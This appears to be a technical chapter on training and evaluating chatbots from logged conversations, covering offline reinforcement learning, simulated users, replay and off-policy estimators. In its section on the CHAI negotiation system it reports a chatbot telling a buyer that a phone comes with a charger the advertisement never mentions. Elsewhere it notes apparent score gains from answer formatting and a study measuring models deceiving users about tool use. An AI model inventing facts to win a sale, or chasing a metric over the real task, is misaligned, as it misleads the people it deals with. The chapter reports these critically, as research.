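| Asking questions | 14.05 |
| Similarity of meaning | 12.85 |
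| The chatbot's own sentiment | 12.05 |

The margins of error are about 2 points, so most of these scores are too close to rank. Still, the chatbot rewarded only for asking questions scored 14.05, which suggests that the KL penalty can keep even an easily exploited reward from ruining a chatbot. The best result, 15.48, was close to the pretrained model's 16.03. The chatbots rewarded for laughter became unusually supportive and cheerful. The reward didn't specify this behavior, but users may well have liked it.

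### Choosing the chatbots by talking to them

The team trained the chatbots only on the log but used live conversations to choose which versions to keep. In 2020 they tried three stopping points for each chatbot, tested the resulting versions themselves and kept the best. They chose the reward weights from three sets in the same way. A developer can do this with little effort and without risk to users, but the published ratings are for chatbots that had already passed a live test. A company that selected its chatbot from the log alone might get a worse one.

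The pretrained models were also weak by later standards. The larger one had about 95 million parameters, and its total score of 18.59 is an average of 3.7 per rating, below the middle of the scale. A KL penalty can only keep a chatbot close to its starting policy, so the same penalty may help more with a better language model.

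## Training language models on logged conversations

The 2019 chatbots started from small models trained on film scripts and Reddit. Developers now start from large language models that already write fluently and use the log mainly to teach them which replies lead to good outcomes. How much a model can learn from a log depends partly on what counts as one action.

### Words, replies or strategies

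A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer can treat each token as an action, or each whole reply, or each strategy, such as offering a fix, and let the language model supply the wording. For a conversation with ten replies of 40 tokens each, the choice looks like this:

| Action | Options at each step | Steps per conversation | Evidence in a typical log |
|---|---|---|---|
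| Token | Tens of thousands | 400 | Many examples of each token, few in the same context |
| Reply | Practically unlimited | 10 | Almost no reply appears twice |
| Strategy | A handful | 10 | Often dozens of examples of each |

Splitting a reply into tokens doesn't add evidence. The reply's importance weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it is the same whether we treat the reply as one action or 40.

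The choice between tokens and whole replies as actions affects how hard the learning is. A network can output a value for every possible token, but credit for the user's final score has to pass back through 400 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, that score counts for only 2% of its value at the first token. With the same discount per reply, it counts for 91% at the first reply because there are far fewer steps. But there are too many possible replies to list, so the learner has to compare a sample of candidates.

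Strategies are much easier to cover than exact replies. The support chatbot's table already groups replies by strategy, with "offer a fix" standing for 720 replies that would all be worded differently. Counting them together is reasonable if the new chatbot's fixes work as well as the old one's. If the company also replaces the model that writes the replies, the average of 0.7 may no longer apply, and the change would not show up in a count of strategies.

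### Two early systems

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) treated whole replies as actions. Its chatbot sold second-hand goods, and its log held negotiations between paid participants who played buyer and seller over 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. A small language model, GPT-2, learned to imitate the log. At each turn it proposed five replies, the system added five possible prices, and a value network scored all 25 combinations. The chatbot then picked a combination at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked.

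Because the candidates come from the language model, the value network does not have to score arbitrary strings, much as BCQ's generative model limits the actions it considers for robots. Verma and colleagues report better prices and more completed deals than earlier reinforcement learning systems achieved. But in their sample conversation, the chatbot tells a buyer that a phone comes with a charger, which the advertisement never mentions. The reward depended only on the sale price and on whether the negotiation ended in a rejection, so it did not penalize invented details.

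Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, used tokens instead. One model imitates the log, and another learns values with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses only logged actions. The system then chooses each token with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, e^{\,b\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))},$$

where $\beta$ is the imitation model and $b$ sets how strongly the values count. This is the same form as a KL-penalised policy whose reference is the model of the log. The imitation model gives a little probability to tokens that the log doesn't support, and their values may be wrong, so Snell and colleagues also add the penalty from conservative Q-learning.

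They use film reviews to show why the values should reflect more than average logged behaviour. In a version with made-up numbers, reviews that begin "The movie was" earn 0.6. Of those that begin "The movie wasn't", 90% complain and earn 0, while 10% continue "just good, it was superb" and earn 1. A method that averages logged outcomes values "wasn't" at 0.1, so its policy avoids that opening. IQL with a high $\tau$ gives "wasn't" a value closer to 1, because it calculates the value as if the policy will choose the good continuation.

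In an experiment with online comments, a model trained with their method on both toxic and harmless examples produced fewer toxic comments than a model that imitated only the harmless ones. Bad examples in a log can therefore be worth keeping, as long as they are labeled with rewards.

### Weighting conversations by their reward

Recent methods often avoid learning Q-values altogether. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, imitate every logged conversation but give more weight to those with higher rewards. The model maximises

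$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[r \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for the whole conversation and can't be negative. The objective comes from importance sampling. The true value of a policy is the average of $u \times r$ over the log, where $u$ is the importance weight, and $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Replacing $u$ with $1 + \log u$ therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's value, and the bound equals the true value when the new policy is the old one. With enough data, any policy that raises the bound must be better than the old policy.

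The guarantee holds, but the improvement can be tiny. In the support chatbot's state B, the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.675 for offering a fix and 0.6 for escalating. The best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to its old probability times this average, so it offers a fix about 91% of the time, up from 90%. It can't offer a fix every time, because the log-probability of each logged escalation would then be minus infinity.

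A second version subtracts the average reward for the same task and divides by the standard deviation. Escalations then have a negative weight on average, so training pushes their probability towards zero. But the positive and negative weights cancel, so the objective stays the same if the policy moves the same fraction of probability from fixes and escalations to refunds. As with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the probability of refunds therefore depends on how the network generalises. Mukherjee and colleagues make only one pass through the data, which probably limits how far the policy drifts.

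They tested both versions on six sets of questions, each in two formats, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second version had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 28% to 70%, compared with 60% for a model that imitated only the best conversations.

The jump in accuracy from 28% probably overstates what the model learned. The reward in training was GPT-4o's overall rating of each conversation, and on this test that rating fell from 5.87 to 5.59. GPT-4o's separate rating for choosing the correct answer also fell slightly. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from stating the answer in a form that the scoring program recognises. The "user" was also a script that asked for a solution, told the model to think harder and asked for a final answer. It never supplied new information, so the experiment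 provides little evidence about whether the method teaches a model to ask useful questions.

### Learning from what the expert asked next

Learn-to-Ask, which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Grounded in Reality*, was designed for logs of expert conversations, such as pharmacists asking customers about their symptoms. It uses the rest of each conversation to judge what the model should do now:

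1. At each turn, a language model reads what came later and lists the important facts that the expert went on to collect.
2. The model in training sees only the conversation so far. It proposes a question and decides whether to continue or stop.
3. A grader gives the question 1 if it targets a fact on the list, 0.5 if it is merely relevant and 0 otherwise.
4. The reward is zero if the model was wrong about continuing. If it was right, the reward is $1 + w \times \text{grade}$, where $w$ sets the importance of the question.

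A small extra term checks the format. With $w = 1$, a well-aimed question gets a reward of 2 and an irrelevant one gets 1. An excellent question gets 0 if the expert had already learned enough.

Two pharmacists may collect the same facts in a different order, so the method rewards a question about any fact still on the list, whereas ordinary imitation would reward only the expert's next question. The method also avoids bootstrapping, because it never estimates the value of a future conversation. But it can't learn to ask a useful question that the experts never asked. Wei and colleagues note that the model copies the experts' habit of finishing within three to five turns, and that it would need an extra reward to ask about allergies where the experts had not.

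They trained on 1,600 real pharmacist conversations and tested on 400 others. In a model with 7 billion parameters, their method raised the share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41%, while imitation lowered it to 8%. Their method also raised how often the model stopped at the right time from 16% to 93%, compared with 74% for imitation. These figures measure agreement with the experts, one turn at a time, in conversations the experts had led.

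Alibaba then deployed a larger model, trained on over 100 times as much data, in a service that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of users a day. In a four-week live test, the model collected complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in a parallel service run by people.

The purchase figure compares the new model with historical data from the human service, not with the test's control group, which used the previous model. Differences in customers or season could therefore explain part of the gain, and a purchase doesn't show that the medicine was right. The deployment is still good evidence that a model trained this way can perform well with real users.

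### Choosing a strategy at each turn

In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose among persuasion strategies. An operator phones residents near a wildfire and tries to convince them to leave. At each turn, IQL picks one of several operator styles based on what the resident just said, and a language model writes a reply in that style. The only reward is a 1 when the resident agrees to evacuate.

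They compared DiPS with the same language model working without any training data:

| Residents | Untrained model | DiPS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated by a language model | 81% | 63% |
| Played by people | 74% | 79% |
| Simulated, after revisions | 88% | 92% |

The order reversed when people replaced the simulator, but the samples were small. The percentages for people are averages over nine characters. In total, DiPS convinced 44 of 54 people and the untrained model convinced 42, a difference too small to show which is better. The gap in the first simulation is also uncertain, because each method had only 27 conversations. In the last test, Zhang and colleagues improved the operator's prompts as well as the simulator, so the better simulator may not account for the whole change.

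Strategies made the log easier to cover, but each training dialogue appears to keep one operator style throughout. The log therefore shows how each style works by itself, with no examples of a switch from gentle to forceful halfway through a call. DiPS adds this switching, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have made some of the simulated conversations incoherent.

One character in the human tests, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, needs someone to send a vehicle. The language models convinced 50% of the people playing him, while human operators in an earlier study convinced 93%. The models often sounded plausible but failed to make a concrete commitment, and no choice of strategy could fix this.

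### When the new model creates its own history

A model trained on logged conversations learns to continue from the old policy's replies, but after release it must continue from its own. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor trained on expert conversations. If the tutor makes a mistake in its first turn, the student may object or become confused. The expert conversations don't include this situation, so the tutor hasn't learned how to recover and may make things worse.

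They bound the effect of this shift. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the difference between the two policies at turn $t$, counting from 0. To calculate it, add up the absolute differences between their probabilities for each reply, then average over the histories that the old policy produces. If a conversation has $H$ turns and no reward is larger than $R$ in size, then

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}})| \le R \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} (H - t)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

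The proof adds up differences over time. Changing the reply at one turn can alter the history at every later turn, but the user's reactions can't make the two sets of histories differ by more than the changes in the replies so far. A deviation at turn $t$ can therefore affect the reward at that turn and every later one, a total of $H - t$ turns.

If the deviation is the same at every turn, the bound is $R\,\varepsilon\,H(H+1)/2$. A deviation of 0.02 means moving 1% of the probability from some replies to others. With that deviation and a largest reward of 1, the bound is 1.1 over 10 turns and 4.2 over 20, so doubling the length almost quadruples the bound.

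An upper bound limits how large the difference can be. It doesn't show that the difference gets close to that limit or that the new policy is worse, so it doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that errors compound quadratically. For the support chatbot's change to "ask, then fix", the bound is 1.92, while the actual difference is 0.064 and is an improvement. The bound also applies to any two policies, however they were trained, so it can't show that training on fixed histories is worse than training in live conversation.

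The quadratic growth also depends on having a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, the same proof gives $R\,\varepsilon\,H$, which is 0.2 for 10 turns and 0.4 for 20. Wang and colleagues' experiments had only a final reward. The tutor's difficulty is still plausible, but we need those experiments to know how much it matters.

### Practising on simulated users

The obvious remedy is to train the model in conversations with a simulated user, so that the training data include reactions to its own replies, but this introduces a new error. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a simulator whose reactions differ from real users' by $\delta_t$ at each turn, with $\delta_t$ in place of $\varepsilon_t$. A simulator that praises bad work could teach the model to produce more of it.

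They tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two tasks. In one, the model helped a student solve hard maths problems. In the other, it helped a user revise a document, and its score, BLEU, measured how closely the wording of the result matched a reference version. Each test used 200 examples, and the table gives the average and standard deviation over three runs.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Document score |
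|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0% ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Plain simulated user | 89.3% ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Calibrated simulated user | 91.5% ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The plain simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. The calibrated simulator was the same model, trained to imitate the user's side of recorded conversations.

On maths, training with the calibrated simulated user clearly beat training on fixed histories. On document editing, training with the plain simulated user left the model worse than no training at all, and the text it generated per conversation grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. The bad simulator did harm even though the reward was objective, since the reward came from a comparison with a reference document and didn't depend on the simulated user's opinion.

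Other differences are too small to trust. The calibrated user leads the plain one by 2.2 points on maths, with a standard error of about 2.1, and leads fixed histories by 0.8 points on documents, with a standard error of about 1.2.

No people took part in the experiment. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in the recorded conversations used for calibration. It also played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers. Calibration therefore taught the simulator to act like the user in the test. The experiment shows that it helps to train with a simulator that resembles the users the model will meet, but it doesn't show that a company can build such a simulator of its customers.

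A company could train a simulator on real customers' messages, as Wang and colleagues propose. But the simulator would have the same gaps as the log, so its response to a refund would also be a guess. The company can at least hold some conversations out of training and check how often the simulator accepts replies that real customers rejected.

### Alternating between logging and training

Instead of simulating users, a company can release a model, log a batch of real conversations, train on them and release the result. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, turn this cycle into an algorithm called IterPO. Each round has three steps:

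1. The current model talks to users, and the company logs the conversations and their outcomes.
2. A second model learns to predict the eventual return from the conversation so far and the next reply. This is an estimate of the current policy's Q-value.
3. The chatbot generates new replies to the logged histories and learns to favour those with high predicted returns.

The method treats each reply as an action when it estimates values, and each token as an action when it trains the chatbot. Because the current model produced the latest log, the second step can use the observed returns and needs no bootstrapping. For the support chatbot, choosing the logged action with the highest value in each state gives "ask, then fix" after one round.

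Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy does at least as well as the old one in every state, judged by the old policy's true Q-values, then it does at least as well over whole conversations. But the learned Q-values are only estimates, and the third step generates replies that may not be in the log. If the model predicted a value of 1.2 for a refund, the chatbot would learn to give refunds. They therefore take only one improvement step per round, because several steps on the same log could quickly lead the policy to replies for which there is no data.

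The next batch would correct the estimate for refunds, though the users in it would get worse service. But if the new chatbot gave a refund to everyone who reached state B, that batch would contain no fixes. The published algorithm learns only from the latest batch, so it would have no data for estimating the value of a fix. The company should keep its old log as well. The scores for fixes still apply if users haven't changed, because a fix ends the conversation. The old returns for asking are less useful, since they depend on what the old chatbot did next.

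Varied replies reduce this problem. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving the model randomly chosen instructions about tone or length while it collects data. The logged returns then come from this more varied policy, so estimating the original policy's value requires a correction such as importance weighting.

In tests on six negotiation tasks, with four rounds of 400 conversations each, IterPO had the best average result on new scenarios in five of the six. In a game about dividing items, its return rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while the best competing method reached 0.60. In Craigslist negotiations it rose from 0.36 to 0.55, but a baseline that treated each turn as a separate decision reached 0.54, so looking ahead added almost nothing there. The score favoured quick agreements, and conversations got shorter, but the final deals also improved in all six tasks.

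A language model again simulated the other party. Unlike real customers, it didn't change between rounds and couldn't be harmed by a bad policy, so the results are stronger evidence for the algorithm than for using it on the public.

### Which approach to use

Training on the log alone exposes no users to an untested model, and Learn-to-Ask shows that it can produce a useful product. It suits a new model that will behave much like the experts in the log. It is a poor choice if the log contains only smooth conversations, because the model will learn little about recovering from its own mistakes. A log that includes mistakes, complaints and successful repairs is more useful for learning recovery than a larger log of smooth conversations.

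I would use simulated users mainly to find failures before release. They cost little enough that a company can run thousands of awkward conversations with them, and a failure in those conversations is a reason to examine the model more closely. Training on simulated users makes sense once the company has checked the simulator against real conversations. The document-editing result suggests that training without this check can be worse than not training at all.

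Alternating is the only one of the three approaches that shows how real users respond to the new model. But it is slow, since each batch may take days or weeks, and every round risks releasing a worse policy. A company that has already logged 1,000 conversations could collect the 1,600 used in each IterPO run. The sensible order is to train the first version on the log with tight constraints, release it to a small share of users, and then loosen the constraints only for replies that have worked in the new conversations.

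## Evaluating a new chatbot on old conversations

Developers often test a new chatbot on conversations they already have. In a replay, a program cuts off a logged conversation just after one of the user's messages, and the new chatbot writes the next reply. A grader, often another language model, then scores that reply. Replay is inexpensive and uses messages from real users, but those users were talking to the old chatbot.

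### How replay can mislead

Suppose a user writes that the app crashes whenever they open a photo. The old chatbot asks what they have tried, and they answer that they have reinstalled the app twice. The chatbot then suggests clearing the cache, which works.

The new chatbot would have opened by telling the user to reinstall the app. But when it is tested on the second turn of the old conversation, it is given the user's message saying they have already done so, suggests clearing the cache, and gets a full score. It would never have received that message from a live user, because it would never have asked the question that prompted it.

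Replay can also underrate a chatbot. Suppose another new chatbot asks when the crashes began, but the program pastes in the user's logged answer about reinstalling. The user then seems to ignore the question, and a grader may blame the chatbot for confusion that the replay caused.

In the support chatbot's log, replay can make a worse policy look better. Consider a new chatbot that offers a fix at every turn and never asks a question. With live users it would earn 0.5, the average for an immediate fix. Now replay the last turn of all 1,000 conversations, using a grader that knows the true average score of every action. The new chatbot offers 200 fixes in state A, worth 0.5 each, and 800 in state B, worth 0.7 each:

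$$\frac{200 \times 0.5 + 800 \times 0.7}{1000} = 0.66.$$

That beats the old chatbot's 0.636, but only because the old chatbot asked 800 useful questions.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for software agents, called mock replay. A new model works through an old investigation using the recorded output of each tool, and a report compares its conclusions with the original ones. If the new model tries a search that wasn't part of the original investigation, the recording doesn't contain the result.

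### What replay can measure

Replay is more reliable for measuring what a chatbot writes than for predicting how users will respond. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used replay at OpenAI to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The new model wrote one reply to each sampled conversation history, and a grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they applied the same grader to the model's real conversations.

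Across 60 predictions, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would be the same as the previous model's. Its worst prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

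Williams and colleagues also checked how much the old histories contributed to these errors. They had GPT-5.4 reply to histories from GPT-5.2's conversations and from its own. The rates from the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and real use, such as tools that behaved differently.

This is good evidence that replay works for successive versions of one product, which probably steer conversations in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that replay works for a chatbot that asks questions where its predecessor gave answers. The 20 rates also don't measure whether the replies helped users.

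### Why word-level weights fail

Importance weights could correct for the old chatbot's influence on the history. Language models assign a probability to every word, so the weights are easy to calculate if the company has access to both models. But they become extreme very quickly. Suppose the new model makes each word in a conversation 1.1 times as likely as the old model did, for example 55% instead of 50%. After 100 words, the weight is

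$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800.$$

If the other 999 conversations in the log had weights of 1, this one would account for 93% of the total weight.

Ratios below 1 don't solve the problem. Suppose each word's ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, so the average ratio is 1 and the average squared ratio is 1.01. The effective sample size is then roughly the number of conversations divided by $1.01^n$, where $n$ is the number of words in each. At 100 words, 1,000 logged conversations provide as much information as about 370 conversations with the new chatbot. At 1,000 words, it takes about 21,000 logged conversations to match one with the new chatbot. Much of this loss comes from differences in wording that users might not notice.

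*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured such weights for agents that answer questions, shop on a simulated website or complete tasks in text-based worlds. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the task. One doubly robust estimate had a magnitude of about $6 \times 10^{20}$, although the score it estimated can't exceed 1.

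### ENIGMA

Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, introduced ENIGMA, which learns the weights instead of multiplying word probabilities. It needs a log of conversations that people have scored, and it works in four steps:

1. It adds dummy turns so that all conversations have the same length, then treats the end of each as the start of another. The underlying method requires a process that never ends.
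2. The new chatbot writes its own reply to each logged history.
3. One network estimates the state-frequency ratio, $\zeta$, for each history and logged reply. A second network, the critic, uses the new replies to check these ratios against the balance equation.
4. The estimate is the weighted average of the logged scores, $\sum_i \zeta_i r_i / \sum_i \zeta_i$.

Exact ratios would be no better than ordinary importance weights. Each state is the entire conversation so far, so there is only one way to reach it, and the exact ratio for a finished conversation equals its importance weight. ENIGMA helps because it approximates this ratio. Both of its networks build on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that tends to represent similar texts in similar ways, so a small change in wording should have little effect on their outputs. A penalty also discourages extreme ratios.

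Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA on 24 flight-booking chatbots. Twenty people talked to each chatbot five times and scored every conversation. ENIGMA estimated each chatbot's average score using only the conversations with the other 23. A second test used 3,316 existing conversations with 29 chatbots built for casual chat. The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual scores, averaged over several kinds of score.

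| Test | ENIGMA | Self-play | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking, all chatbots | 0.96 | 0.73 | -0.04 |
| Flight booking, better chatbots only | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Casual chat | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Casual chat, similar chatbots removed from the log | 0.65 | 0.36 | Not tested |

In self-play, the chatbot talks to another program instead of a person. BLEU is a kind of replay, because the chatbot replies to a logged history and BLEU compares that reply with the one in the log. For flight booking, BLEU scores were almost unrelated to the scores people gave.

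The last row is the most relevant to a company whose new chatbot differs from its old ones. The researchers already had over 400,000 conversations in which human agents sold flights, but those agents almost always succeeded, so the data covered few of the failures a chatbot might produce. The researchers therefore collected new conversations with chatbots similar to the ones they wanted to evaluate. The support company has conversations from only one chatbot, so it shouldn't expect correlations near 0.96.

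### Reusing people's preferences

Some logs record which of several replies people preferred. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses such logs to estimate how often people would prefer the first reply in a list written by a new model. It adapts the standard estimators: a reward model, importance weights and a doubly robust combination of the two.

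They also introduce a version that assumes people's preferences depend on which replies they see, but not on the order. It gives a weight to the set of replies, $S_t$, instead of the ordered list:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\nu(S_t)}{\nu_0(S_t)}\,\pi(a_t^* \mid S_t).$$

Here $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are the probabilities that the new and old models produce that set, and $\pi(a_t^* \mid S_t)$ is the probability that the new model would put people's favourite reply first. Suppose the only possible replies are a fix and an escalation, and every list contains both. The old model puts the escalation first 10% of the time, and the new model does so 50% of the time. Ordinary weighting gives lists with the escalation first a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Weighting by set gives every list a weight of 1, because both models always produce the same set.

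Bhargava and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts with seven replies each. Phi3 was the old model, and the new models were mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3. The set-based weights had the lowest error for lists of more than two replies, while ordinary weights had the highest error at every length. The test was easier than a real release because both models chose from the same seven replies, and a model that writes new replies would have no logged preferences for them.

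The measure also compares a model's first reply only with that model's other replies, so a model that produced two bad replies could score well by putting the less bad one first. Because each prompt is separate, the estimators can't predict how the user would continue the conversation.

### Playing the new agent forward

Another option is to learn a model of the environment and let the new agent interact with it. This resembles training on simulated users, but the purpose is only to estimate a score. Liu and colleagues call their version ADWM:

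1. It takes an opening from the log, such as a web page and a task, and compresses it into 64 numbers.
2. The new agent reads a translation of these numbers and chooses an action.
3. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into data in small steps, generates the next observation in compressed form.
4. Another network predicts the reward. The process repeats until the model predicts that the episode has ended or reaches a limit of 30 steps.

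ADWM averages the predicted scores over at least 32 simulated episodes. It generates each observation all at once, which avoids the errors that build up when a language model writes a page one word at a time. Errors can still build up from one step to the next.

Gaps in the log can affect these predictions in several ways. The openings all come from the log, and the diffusion model learns to produce observations like the logged ones. In most of the tests, the model's list of actions contained only those the old agents had taken. A similar model of the support chatbot's users would not have refunds on its list.

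ADWM also steers the simulated observations towards futures in which the new agent's actions are likely. This is hard to justify, because a user reacts to what the chatbot says, regardless of which chatbot says it. Liu and colleagues claim that their formula exactly reproduces the new agent's behaviour when the model of the log is perfect. But the formula multiplies the old policy's probabilities by the new policy's without dividing the old ones out. Suppose the old chatbot offers a fix 90% of the time and escalates 10% of the time, while the new one does each half the time. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 90% and 10%, the same as the old chatbot's behaviour.

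In the simulations, the new agent still chooses its own actions, so this mistake affects only the simulated reactions. The steering may still be a useful heuristic, because removing it on the shopping site reduced the rank correlation with real results from 0.90 to 0.30.

Over six tests, ADWM's rank correlation averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for weighted importance sampling. But five of those tests each compared five versions of one agent, with the versions taking random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. On these five tests, ranking the versions from least random (best) to most random (worst) would have averaged about 0.93, compared with ADWM's 0.82. ADWM's predicted scores were also far too high. For one agent doing simulated household tasks, it predicted a score of 0.78 for the fully random version, which never succeeded in 72 real episodes.

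None of these tests involved human users. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) reports on 87,000 decisions by people playing a game in which artificial agents tried to persuade them. The researchers trained a model on games with some agents and tested its predictions on games with others. Adding simulated games to the training data improved accuracy by 7.1% on the hardest 15% of cases. Predicting a choice in a fixed game is probably much easier than predicting what a user will type.

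### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) avoids word-level weights by leaving the language model unchanged. Seven students used a health coach and rated 280 of its 350 replies from 1 to 5 stars. The study evaluates two choices the coach makes at each turn, which together give eight combinations. The coach can search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and it can answer concisely or in detail.

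Nobody had recorded the coach's probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae trained a model to estimate them. They used weighted importance sampling for tool results and engagement, and a doubly robust estimator for user ratings, with a correction for unrated replies. They capped the weights at 50.

| Policy | Tool results and engagement | User ratings (standardised) | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
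| Never use a tool | 0.328 | -0.623 | 0.044 (-0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | -0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Use simple rules | 0.309 | -0.625 | 0.006 (-0.111 to 0.174) |
| Adjust the rules for health literacy | 0.253 | -0.656 | 0.113 (-0.016 to 0.284) |

The policy of always using a tool has the highest combined score, but the lowest score for tool results and engagement and the second-lowest for ratings. Its lead therefore depends on how the study combines these parts, which are weighted differently for users with high and low health literacy. The policy's interval also overlaps all the others.

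The study then divides users by health literacy and self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to cope with problems. The next table shows the estimates for always using a tool minus those for never using one.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Tool results and engagement | User ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | -0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | -0.431 |
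| Low | High | -0.315 | -1.436 |

Ozolcer and Bae conclude that constant tool use raises the average but harms users with low literacy and high self-efficacy.

### How much the sample can support

The sample is large enough to estimate the coach's average rating among these students. Only 1.6% of the variation in ratings was between users. If that figure is right and each student gave about 40 ratings, the 280 ratings estimate the average about as precisely as 170 independent ratings would, with a margin of error of about 0.14 stars.

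The subgroup result has much less support. With seven people in four groups, at least one group contains only one person. The study doesn't report group sizes or intervals for the differences between policies within each group. The drop of 1.436 may be real for the person or people in that group, but it can't show that other people with low literacy and high self-efficacy would react the same way.

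The group estimates also don't fit the overall estimates. Always using a tool scores higher for tool results and engagement in three groups but 0.099 lower overall. If these were simple averages, more than half the turns would have to come from the fourth group, and the overall gap in ratings would be about 1. The reported gap is 0.031. This may be because the weighting gives a group more influence under one policy than under the other, which would make the comparison unfair.

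Errors in the estimated probabilities add more uncertainty. The estimates for tool choices were off by about 0.16 on average. If the coach chose a tool 30% of the time in some situation but the model estimated 14%, the weight would be more than twice its correct size.

Like replay, the method takes each logged history as given. Ozolcer and Bae don't claim that it gives an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. A coach that used a tool at every turn might have a more impatient user by turn ten than the one in the logs.

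They acknowledge that the sample is small and narrow. Their result is a good reason to report scores by group and to test constant tool use on more people, but it isn't strong enough to justify giving different groups different coaches.

### A procedure for using old conversations

The support company can get useful information from its log before anyone talks to the new chatbot:

1. **Replay the opening messages.** The old chatbot had no influence on a user's first message, so this is a fair test of the new chatbot's first reply if users still bring the same problems.
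2. **Replay later turns to find bad replies.** Grade only the new reply, and ignore the logged score and whatever the user wrote next. This could reveal that the chatbot offers refunds, but not how users feel about them.
3. **Find where the conversations diverge.** Note the first turn at which the new chatbot's reply differs in substance from the logged one. Give less weight to replays of later turns.
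4. **Estimate scores for a few types of reply.** Use recorded probabilities if they exist, and report the effective sample size. If the log has no examples of a choice, don't give it a score.
5. **Test the estimator on an earlier release.** Use conversations from older chatbots to predict the current chatbot's score, then compare the prediction with its actual score. The company can do this only if it kept those older logs.

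Some questions will still need live users:

| Question about the new chatbot | Can old conversations answer it? |
|---|---|
| How does it reply to common opening messages? | Yes, if users haven't changed |
| How often does it break a rule? | Approximately, if its conversations resemble the logged ones |
| Will it score higher than the old chatbot? | Only if the log covers its choices well |
| How will users react to a new kind of reply? | No |
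| Can it recover from its own mistakes? | Only if the log contains similar mistakes and recoveries |
| Does it serve a small group badly? | They can suggest a problem, but confirming it takes more people from that group |

More conversations with the same few people won't be enough to answer the last question. If people's reactions to constant tool use had a standard deviation of 1 on the rating scale, the health-coach researchers would need at least 16 people in a group to estimate the group's average reaction to within 0.5.
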